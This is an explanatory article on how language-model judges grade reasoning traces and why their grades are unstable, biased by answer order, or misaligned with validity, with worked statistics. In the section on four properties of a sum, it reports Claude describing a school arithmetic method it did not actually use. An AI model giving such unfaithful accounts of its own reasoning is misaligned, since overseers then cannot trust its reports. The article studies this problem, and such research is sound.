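# Language models as judges of reasoning: why their grades are unstable and can rank models backwards

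## What does a language model measure when it grades reasoning?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. Researchers call this writing a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A second model, called an LLM judge, can then grade the trace by giving it a mark, preferring it to another trace, or pointing to the step where it goes wrong. Human grading is slow and expensive, and LLM judges have spread quickly as a substitute. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for their grades: comparing models, improving a model during training, and producing or labelling data.

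When a problem has a known answer, a program can check the final answer and ignore the working, but this misses solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong argument. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics read solutions by open-weight models of the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a false step in 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% on two harder sets, and 51.8% on the hardest, olympiad-level set.

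Stronger models still reach right answers through faulty reasoning. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 contained a reasoning error, about one in six. A model can reach the right answer without sound reasoning by recalling it, guessing, or making a mistake whose effect cancels out. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the panel of judges in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) flagged about one defect per trace when the final answer was right, compared with nearly five when it was wrong. Those counts come from models, so they include any errors the models made in judging.

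Many other tasks, such as giving advice, have no answer key. For safety, developers also want to check traces for signs of misconduct. There too, the output may look acceptable even though something was wrong with how the model reached it.

### One grading call

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, print their whole grading prompt, which makes it a convenient specimen. They send the judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, a message with the question, the full trace, the correct answer and a rubric, meaning a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. The rubric has four criteria (faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality), each on a scale from 1 to 5. For coherence, a trace earns 5 if every step follows naturally from the one before and 1 if the steps are disjointed and random. The judge checks the steps against the criteria and returns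 four whole numbers. The researchers then rescale each mark *s* and take the average:

reasoning score = average of (*s* − 1)/4 over the four criteria

Marks of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give (1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75.

Across 54 combinations of model and test set, three of the four marks (faithfulness, coherence and utility) had rank correlations with each other of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Factuality correlated less closely with them, at 0.35 to 0.61. *Brittlebench* (2026) had a judge mark several dimensions from 0 to 100, found that all of them correlated at 0.9 or more, and kept only the overall quality mark. The marks may agree because models that reason well do so on every dimension, or because the judge forms one general impression and repeats it in each mark, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

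### Other ways of asking

The procedure above, in which the judge grades one trace on one scale, is called pointwise grading. The judge's instructions vary a lot. A prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) instructs the judge to solve the problem itself first, check whether the response reaches the right answer and whether every step is sound, and then give a single mark from 1 to 5. A low mark can therefore mean a wrong answer after tidy working, or a right answer after a false step. The *Brittlebench* prompt is meant to separate the quality of the reasoning from the correctness of the answer. It leaves the final answer out of the trace and instructs the judge to ignore whether the model got the question right, although it does show the judge the correct answer.

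*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) formalises pairwise grading as a choice between two responses to the same question. The judge doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but pairwise grading takes more calls than scoring each response once. Ten traces make 45 pairs, which require 90 calls if the researcher shows each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. The choice also doesn't establish that the winning trace is valid, since both may be invalid. Researchers can turn pointwise marks into pairwise choices by comparing the marks. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does this to compare pointwise and pairwise grading with a listwise format, which ranks many responses at once.

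In step-by-step grading, the judge looks for where a trace goes wrong. In *ProcessBench* it must return the number of the earliest false step, or −1 if there is none. It looks only for the earliest because steps after an error can be hard to classify. If a solution finds *x* = 2 where it should find *x* = 3, the later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use a wrong value, so it is unclear whether they are correct. Another version shows the judge one step at a time, which lets false alarms accumulate. A judge that wrongly objects to 3% of sound steps, independently each time, will object to at least one step in 46% of sound twenty-step traces.

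Any of these formats can include a reference, either the correct answer alone or a full worked solution. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge scores a student's solution against a reference answer and a rubric, with partial credit, so missing steps affect the score. One of the judges in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, writes its own reference answer before it compares two responses.

Giving judges a reference answer helps them catch wrong answers, but it may not help them check the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues had eight judges read their physics traces, first blind and then with the certified correct answer. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed traces that the judge flags and the share of sound traces that it passes, with 0.5 as chance) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers, which the judges flagged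 30 percentage points more often. On the 24 traces that reached the right answer despite an error, the flagging rate fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3), so this small sample gives no sign that the reference helped judges check the argument. When the researchers instead presented a trace's own wrong answer as the certified one, the flagging rate was 66 points lower than with the true reference. Of 99 questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

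### A standard borrowed from preference

Language models had already been tried as graders, but the practice took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues studied it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on writing, role-play, mathematics, coding and other subjects, and asked GPT-4 to compare the replies of six chatbots. In the default prompt, they told it to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, voted on the same kind of comparison. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for the first turn were 66% and 63%.

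This was good evidence that GPT-4 picked the replies people pick, but the same paper also contains early evidence that it could misjudge whether a derivation holds. On ten mathematics questions, each tested with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, and showing it an answer it had worked out separately reduced it to 3. In one example, the correct total for a pile of books was $280. GPT-4 correctly computed the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but then added them up to $295, the figure in one of the two answers it was judging. When the researchers asked it the question on its own, it gave $280. Current models do not make that mistake with sums of this size, so the failure rates are out of date, but the replies people prefer are still not always the ones that are logically correct.

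Chehbouni and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of measurement theory. Reliability means that repeating a measurement gives the same result, and measurement validity means that the score reflects what it is supposed to reflect. A judge that gave every long trace a 5 would be perfectly reliable but would be measuring length. Early work on judges argued for measurement validity by showing that their scores correlated with human ratings, but this argument is only as strong as the ratings. If the human raters went by how an answer reads, a judge that agrees with them is also grading how it reads.

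### Four properties of one sum

A grade for reasoning might track any of four properties, and a small example separates them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. It reports two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools, which goes roughly: "6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; the answer is 95."

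The answer is correct, and the trace is valid because each step follows from the earlier steps and the facts of arithmetic. The trace is also plausible, because a reader finds it convincing, but it is not faithful, because the model did not get its answer that way. If the middle step left out the carried 1 and read "3 + 5 = 9", the answer would still be correct, but that step would be false, and a reader in a hurry might well miss the error. A third trace, "the sum is somewhere in the nineties and ends in 5, so 95", would be closer to the process seen with the tracing tools, but a teacher would probably like it least.

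| Trace for 36 + 59 | Answer correct | Valid | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School method | yes | yes | yes | no |
| School method, carry left out | yes | no | at a glance | no |
| Rough size plus last digit | yes | yes, if the reader grants the estimate | less so | closer |

In the example, Claude gave its account afterwards, when asked, but a model that writes out its steps before answering may actually use them. Anthropic also notes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation inside the model.

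*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines the last two properties in much the same way and argues that training widens the gap between them. Models learn from human text and human approval to produce explanations that people find sensible, but nothing in this training guarantees that the explanations match the models' computation.

A judge also needs different things to grade each of the four properties. To grade the answer's correctness, it needs an answer key or the ability to solve the problem. A careful reader who knows the subject can judge validity from the text. Plausibility is the reader's own impression. Faithfulness depends on how the model actually computed the answer, which the text alone can't establish. The school-method trace would read exactly the same if the model really had carried the 1. So when a rubric includes faithfulness, a judge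 that sees only the text has little besides plausibility to base its grade on.

### What the rubrics mean by their words

Rubrics seldom use these terms consistently. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the field and sorts its criteria into four groups. Groundedness means that a step agrees with the information in the question. Validity means that the step contains no error of inference or calculation. Coherence means that earlier steps have supplied what the step needs, so "next, we add 42 to 16" fails if no earlier step explains where the 42 came from. Utility means that the step helps to reach the correct answer.

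The term "faithfulness" causes the most confusion. The survey found that it most often means consistency with the question and the previous steps, and only in some papers a true account of how the model got its answer. Pathak and colleagues use the consistency sense, defining faithful reasoning as reasoning that is internally consistent, follows logical rules and takes no hidden shortcuts. A trace can score 5 on their rubric and still be unfaithful in the sense used in the table above. Readers need the rubric to know what a judge that "rates faithfulness" is measuring.

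It is also unclear whether a solution that skips a step is "valid", so a judge that accepts gaps would look poor on one test and sensible on another. For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built flawed solutions with correct answers, some of them by deleting an essential step, and they count it as a mistake when a judge gives such a solution full marks. Yeadon and colleagues told their annotators that an omitted proof is not in itself an error. Similarly, under the survey's definitions, a gap makes the next step incoherent but not invalid.

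A model that judges one criterion well may not judge another well. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results and found that models' scores for groundedness and validity were only weakly related, although models that were good at spotting contradictions between steps were also good at spotting missing premises.

### Comparing a judge with the truth

To find out what a judge measures, researchers compare its grades with ground truth, an independent standard such as expert labels or errors that somebody planted on purpose. Much of the evidence takes the form of a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how far two orderings agree. Suppose five traces have a true order from 1 (best) to 5, and a judge orders them like this:

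| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge's rank | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Squared difference | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Spearman's rho works from the differences in rank, *d*. With *n* items and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. Kendall's tau looks at pairs. It takes the number of pairs that the judge puts in the right order (*C*), subtracts the number in the wrong order (*D*), and divides by the number of pairs:

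τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Five traces make ten pairs. The judge orders two correctly, A before B and D before E, and eight incorrectly, so τ = (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. Rho is further from zero for the same ranking because it squares the rank differences, which gives large displacements more weight.

Without ties, tau equals twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus 1, which here is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. A judge that orders half of all pairs correctly has a tau of 0, and one that orders 40% correctly has a tau of −0.2, which is worse than guessing. Tau can be negative if the judge rewards something, such as polish, that the better traces have less of. It can also be negative by chance when there are few items. Of the 120 possible orderings of five traces, 8 give a rho of −0.8 or lower, so random shuffling would produce such a result about 7% of the time.

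Marks from 1 to 5 produce many ties, which the simple formula can't handle. The usual fix is tau-b, which replaces the denominator with √((*C* + *D* + *T*₁)(*C* + *D* + *T*₂)), where *T*₁ counts the pairs that tie only in the true ranking and *T*₂ counts those that tie only in the judge's.

Other studies report plain agreement, which can flatter a judge. Pathak and colleagues found their judge within one mark of a human annotator 78% of the time. Two graders who picked marks from 1 to 5 at random would manage that 52% of the time, and more often if both favoured the same few marks. (The rank correlation with the annotators, 0.73, is the more informative figure.) Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each grader uses each label, then

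κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

If 90 of 100 traces are sound and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. The formula is α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be used with more than two graders and with missing grades, and it can count a 2 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and a negative value means agreement is worse than chance.

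Ground truth needs the same scrutiny. Yeadon and colleagues built theirs from physicists' annotations and, separately, a debate between two AI models. When both methods yielded a first false step, the two steps matched 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for steps picked at random. These figures give a kappa of about 0.43, so the team settled the disputed cases one by one.

When each trace is either sound or flawed and the judge gives it a score, the common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of sound traces that the judge accepts against the share of flawed ones it accepts, as the pass mark moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen sound trace scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Because 2 × AUROC − 1 is a rank correlation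 between score and truth, an AUROC below 0.5 means the correlation is negative. If only trace A in the example is sound, it scores higher than one of the four flawed traces, so the AUROC is 0.25 and the correlation is −0.5. If A and B are both sound, they score lower than every flawed trace and the AUROC is 0. The judge's ranking is the same in both cases, and the AUROC changes only because B is now counted as sound.

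A checker can score high on these measures without reading the reasoning. If it read only the last line of each physics trace and flagged wrong answers, it would flag 83 of the 237 traces and pass the other 154. All 83 contain an error, so it would agree with the experts' labels 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79 and an AUROC of 0.89. But it would miss all 24 traces that contain a reasoning error and still end in the right answer.

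## Does the same judge give the same reasoning the same score twice?

Judges often grade the same trace inconsistently, which makes it harder to compare their grades with the truth. The same model can grade the same text differently on the next call, and small changes to the prompt or format can change the winner of a comparison. Most of the evidence comes from general text such as chat replies and summaries, but one large audit used reasoning traces.

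### An audit with arithmetic traces

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to know if a model can tell from a solution's opening steps whether the solution will reach the right answer. They preregistered the study, fixing the pass marks in advance, and required the judge's readings to be stable before they would test anything else. The judge failed twice, so they never tested their original question and reported the failures instead. They logged 52,988 attempted requests, but the two main results rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

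In the main run, a model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, a Qwen model, saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the steps of one solution and had to answer A or B, where one letter meant the final answer would be correct and the other meant it would be wrong. The researchers used the probabilities the judge assigned to the two letters to give every partial solution a score from 0 to 1. They then ranked the four solutions to each problem by this score.

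An earlier version of the test had shown that the letters themselves mattered. When the researchers swapped the meanings of A and B, the ranking of the four solutions tended to turn around, with a median rank correlation of −0.63 between the two orders. They then converted the probabilities into log-odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and asked every question both ways:

score = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2

label bias = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/2

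*z*₁ and *z*₂ are the log-odds of "correct" under the two ways of assigning meanings to the letters. If the letters made no difference, the bias would be close to 0. Its median was +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones, so one assignment widened the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions, and the other narrowed it. Averaging *z*₁ and *z*₂ cancels most of this effect.

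When the researchers repeated questions in the same session, the averaged score typically moved by only 0.007, but the rankings changed much more. The median rank correlation between the original and repeated rankings was 0.40, well below the 0.90 the researchers had required. The scores for each problem's four solutions were so close together that tiny changes reordered them. They typically spanned about 0.011, and the median smallest gap between neighbouring scores was 0.0000000003. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank them by. Rankings were most repeatable when the judge was shown half of the steps, with a median correlation of 0.77. The median was 0 when it was shown a quarter of the steps or all of them.

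The required 0.90 was also strict. Swapping two neighbours among four solutions lowers Spearman's rho to 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8, so without ties, a group passes only if the order of all four solutions stays the same. Zhu and Zhang say that their choice of problems produced the near-ties, so the 0.40 mainly describes rankings of traces that hardly differ. Such rankings are common in practice, for example when a developer samples several solutions from one model and keeps the best.

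In the other main test, the judge ranked ten partial solutions at once. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 such requests, waited at least a day and sent them again unchanged. They got the same ranking 78 times, but the test required 99. This measure is strict too, because one swapped pair out of 45 counts as a failure. The top choice stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of the pairs kept their order. Someone who only needs the best solution would see much less instability than someone who uses the whole ranking.

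The researchers repeated the requests five times on each of two days. Median agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days, so there was no sign that the model had changed overnight. The problem wasn't specific to one company, since models from DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and Qwen reproduced their own rankings 74% to 88% of the time.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the grade

The usual way to make a judge repeatable is to set its temperature to 0. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a number *a*ᵢ for each possible token *i* and picks that token with probability

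*p*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1, the model sometimes picks a less likely token. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so the model should write the same thing every time.

In practice, the numbers *a*ᵢ can differ slightly between runs. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Commercial servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of the arithmetic can depend on the size of the batch. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model writes, and all the text after it may differ.

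Zhu and Zhang ran an open-weight judge on their own server, with software designed to make the results independent of the batch. When the server was otherwise idle, 98.7% of the rankings repeated exactly. With eight other streams of requests running, 89.3% did. Load can therefore cause as much instability as they saw on commercial servers, although they couldn't establish that it was the cause there.

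Studies of general text find that setting the temperature to 0 usually makes a judge's scores more consistent, though how much depends on the model. In *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026), five judges graded a company chatbot's answers for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. At temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores hardly varied. The two GPT-4o models' scores varied less than at temperature 1, but the two Claude models' scores varied about as much. Completeness was the least stable criterion. At temperature 1, Gemini gave some answers full marks for accuracy in some runs and zero in others.

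*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on standard chat benchmarks, all through the same cloud platform. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, flipped about 5% of its verdicts, but the flips mostly cancelled out over hundreds of prompts. It put the same models in the top three, the top five and so on in all ten runs, although adjacent models in the middle of the ranking sometimes swapped places. For the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. A benchmark average can therefore be fairly stable when the individual grades aren't, but that doesn't help much if the grades are used one at a time, for instance to decide which traces to train on.

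Making a judge's grades repeatable doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each on summaries and chat replies. Agreement between a judge's own runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 to 0.79 when judges labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source article, and 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose between chat replies. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8. Turning off sampling gave one fixed label per summary, but those labels were no more accurate than the labels from a typical single run with sampling. For Qwen 3, the best judge, balanced accuracy was 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% for the average single run with sampling, and 80.6% for the majority vote of three runs. With sampling off, a judge may still give two labels nearly equal probability, but the user no longer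 sees the label change between runs.

### How many runs make a stable verdict

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how quickly a majority settles. The 29 test questions were mostly general, with three on reasoning and three on mathematics. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each chose between two good answers to every question 50 times at temperature 1. The study defines the flip rate as the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

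flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict)/(all runs)

A 35–15 split gives a flip rate of 30%, and two runs picked at random would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of questions accounted for most of the flips. The highest flip rate, 56%, was on a reasoning question. It could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers, so some of the flips reflect a preference for one position. At temperature 0, the two judges' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

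A single run matched the 50-run majority 87% of the time. Three runs were enough to match it about 90% of the time, and 11 runs were enough for 95%. But on the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough for 95%. Probability explains why close cases need so many runs. If 70% of a judge's runs favour answer A, a majority of 11 independent runs will pick A 92% of the time, but this falls to 63% if only 55% of runs favour A.

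Repeating one prompt also can't show whether a different prompt would change the verdict. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt for ten questions without changing its meaning, the majority winner changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

A judge's judgments may also conflict when only the grading format changes. For example, it might give trace A a 4 and trace B a 3 when it grades them separately, but pick B when it compares them side by side.

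A judge can, by chance, give the higher mark to the answer it scores lower on average. In Yagubyan's study, repeated marks for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the gap is 0.3 and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two single marks has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85, and the answer with the lower average gets the higher mark about 36% of the time.

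The contradiction can also be systematic. If B checks its result at the end and A doesn't, the judge may ignore the missing check when it scores A alone but weigh it heavily when comparing A with B. On a coarse scale, both traces may get a 4 even though the judge consistently prefers one.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted these conflicts for replies to general chat questions. A pair of replies counts as a conflict unless the marks and the comparison favour the same reply or both show a tie. The conflict rate was 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Not all of these conflicts are reversals, because a tie in one format and a preference in the other also counts. In the one case they tested, the rate was higher after extra training in reasoning, at 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 59% for a version of it trained on the outputs of the reasoning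 model DeepSeek-R1.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives separate results for mathematics, where the task is closer to grading reasoning. Its test set, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different strength, and in the hard version they all come from one model. On easy mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate scores agreed with its direct comparisons 72% of the time, and GPT-5-Chat's agreed 74% of the time. On hard ones, the figures were 51% and 48%.

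### Preferences that go round in a circle

If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. Preferences with this property are called transitive. If the judge prefers C to A instead, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking of the three can match all its verdicts.

A circle can arise from a sensible-looking rule. Suppose a judge compares three traces on three criteria and always picks the one that is better on at least two:

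| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose trace A beats B on completeness and brevity, B beats C on completeness and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. These verdicts form a circle, and the judge would give them every time, so repeating the comparisons would not expose the problem. Circles also arise by chance. If three traces are equally good and the judge picks a winner at random for each pair, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular. Pointwise marks can never form a circle, because numbers have an order, but that order may be just as arbitrary.

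Feng and colleagues measured such contradictions by having each judge compare all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. They then calculated the fewest verdicts that would have to change to make the ranking consistent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average was 1.1 on the easy set and 4.1 on the hard set. For GPT-5-Chat, it was 2.2 and 6.7.

Most of this inconsistency comes from judges changing their verdict when the order of a pair is swapped, rather than from circular preferences. On the hard set, Gemini gave incompatible verdicts in the two orders for 25% of the pairs, or about 3.75 of 15. Each of those pairs needs at least one change, so only about 0.3 of Gemini's 4.1 changes have another cause. GPT-5-Chat gave incompatible verdicts for 44% of the hard pairs, which leaves about 0.2 of its 6.7 changes. So when a judge prefers the same item in both orders,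 that preference seldom conflicts with its others. Verdicts from twenty graduate-level students needed 2.2 changes on the easy set and 6.5 on the hard set, but different students judged the two orders, so these figures also include disagreement between people.

Wang and colleagues counted how many groups of replies contained at least one contradiction. For Llama 3.1 70B, 7% of groups of four and 15% of groups of five did. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12% and 24%. Larger groups are more likely to contain a contradiction because a group of four contains four sets of three, while a group of five contains ten.

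Ties caused most of these contradictions, typically when the judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred A to C. This may not be a mistake, because A could be slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, with only the combined difference large enough for the judge to detect. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever a verdict changed with the order of the replies, so a preference for one position could create ties that led to contradictions. Because the headline percentages include contradictions involving ties, outright circles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, must be rarer than those percentages.

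### The same verdict for different reasons

Judges usually give a reason with their grade, and the reason can change when the grade doesn't. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested this on general text, using performance reviews and career statements that language models had written from invented employee profiles. Four judges answered yes/no questions about whether each text followed its instructions, with 90 runs per text at temperature 0. On average, more than 99% of the verdicts agreed. To compare the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the key part of each one, such as a number or a quotation, grouped equivalent parts and calculated the share of runs in the largest group.

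When the judge was asked whether a review had at most 200 words, the largest group held only 19% of the runs. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another while answering "yes" both times. When it had to find a specific phrase in the text, the share was 99%. For style and tone, the share ranged from 35% to 83%, though some of that variation may be rewording rather than a different reason. The word counts are clearer evidence, because at most one of two different counts can be right. The verdict may still be correct, since an exact count isn't needed to see that a short text is under the limit. But the verdict can't reliably depend on the stated count, and an auditor who reads only one run couldn't know that.

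Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, grade mathematical reasoning with yes/no questions. They give the judge a checklist for each problem, and for each item it reports whether the solution meets the description and which step the answer refers to. Two runs could therefore agree on the verdict but name different steps. This would matter because their system applies the reward or penalty for an item only to the step the judge names.

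### Where the grades repeat almost perfectly

Some judges return the same verdict every time they are given the same prompt. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open-weight models on response pairs from JudgeBench, which includes reasoning and mathematics problems, and from the general chat questions of MT-Bench. In a check on 100 pairs, repeating the prompt changed no verdict for any judge, but swapping the order of the two responses changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. Repeating a prompt can therefore make a judge look perfectly reliable even when its verdicts depend heavily on an irrelevant factor such as response order.

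These judges and Shergadwala's had much simpler tasks than the judges that had to rank ten solutions. With only two possible verdicts, a small disturbance changes the result only if the judge is close to undecided, whereas a ranking of ten can have many near-ties that flip. The size of the real differences between solutions also matters. Zhu and Zhang later built new sets of ten partial solutions, each with one correct solution and nine with a planted arithmetic error, all in the same wording. Over four runs a few minutes apart, only 19 of the 765 comparisons between a correct and a flawed solution changed. But for one type of error, an off-by-one slip that made the result wrong by 100% or more, the judge ranked the correct solution above the flawed one in only 12 of 36 judgments.

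## If judges agree with each other, are they right?

When judges from several companies give a trace the same grade, their agreement is evidence that the grade is right only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a proof claims that every continuous function has a derivative somewhere. The claim is false, but judges that picked up the same misconception from similar training data would all accept it on every run.

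Reliable judges can also overlook what they are supposed to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or format, while others changed the claim itself, for instance by deleting a "may" or extending a result from one group to all groups. Human annotators confirmed the direction of these changes to the claims. The researchers compared the judges at thresholds where at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits. On average, 94.5% stayed the same after those edits, but only 31.9% changed when the claim did. The judges were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened than when it had been made more certain. They may have missed fewer changes than these results suggest, because some judges may have marked an altered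 claim down without crossing the threshold.

### Twenty-one judges on three test sets

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest audit of this kind, covering 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. For all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

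Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the drop, can't explain all of it. If two graders agree a third of the time by chance, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.77. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie, but kappa probably includes them. In the original MT-Bench study, including ties lowered GPT-4's agreement from 85% to 66%, which would correspond to a kappa of about 0.49. So roughly half of the drop may come from ties.

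The judges' ranking also depended on the test set. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the abstract gives the largest shift as 14). The kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences can move a judge many places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. MT-Bench records which reply people preferred, while JudgeBench records which one is objectively correct. A developer who picks a judge for its score on preferences may therefore get one that is poor at identifying correct answers.

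Two judges were almost perfectly repeatable but strongly favored one position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest score, 0.992, but when it judged every pair in both orders, its share of verdicts for the first reply was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and was 12.5 points away. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of seven other judges, so those judges might do better in normal use.

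### Legal reasoning and a noisy human standard

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared how LLM judges and people grade legal reasoning. GPT-5.4 predicted how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in freedom-of-expression cases and explained why. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then marked how fully each explanation covered the four steps of the legal test, using the Court's judgment as a reference. The LLM judges agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha 0.41) much more than the students did (0.09). But the rank correlation between each LLM judge and the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the LLM judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

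The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the students' marks had little variation for a judge to track. Most were near the top of the scale, and any two students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. When nearly everyone gives a 4 or a 5, chance alone would produce close agreement, so alpha stays low.

Classical test theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *m* raters has reliability

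*R* = *mr*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

and even a judge that knew the true quality exactly would be expected to correlate only √*R* with that average. Taking alpha as the reliability of one student, *R* = 0.27/1.18 ≈ 0.23 and √*R* ≈ 0.48. The best judge's 0.33 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.7 with true quality, and the worst judge's 0.16 to about 0.3. With only 22 cases, these estimates are very uncertain. The data fit both a fairly good judge and a poor one.

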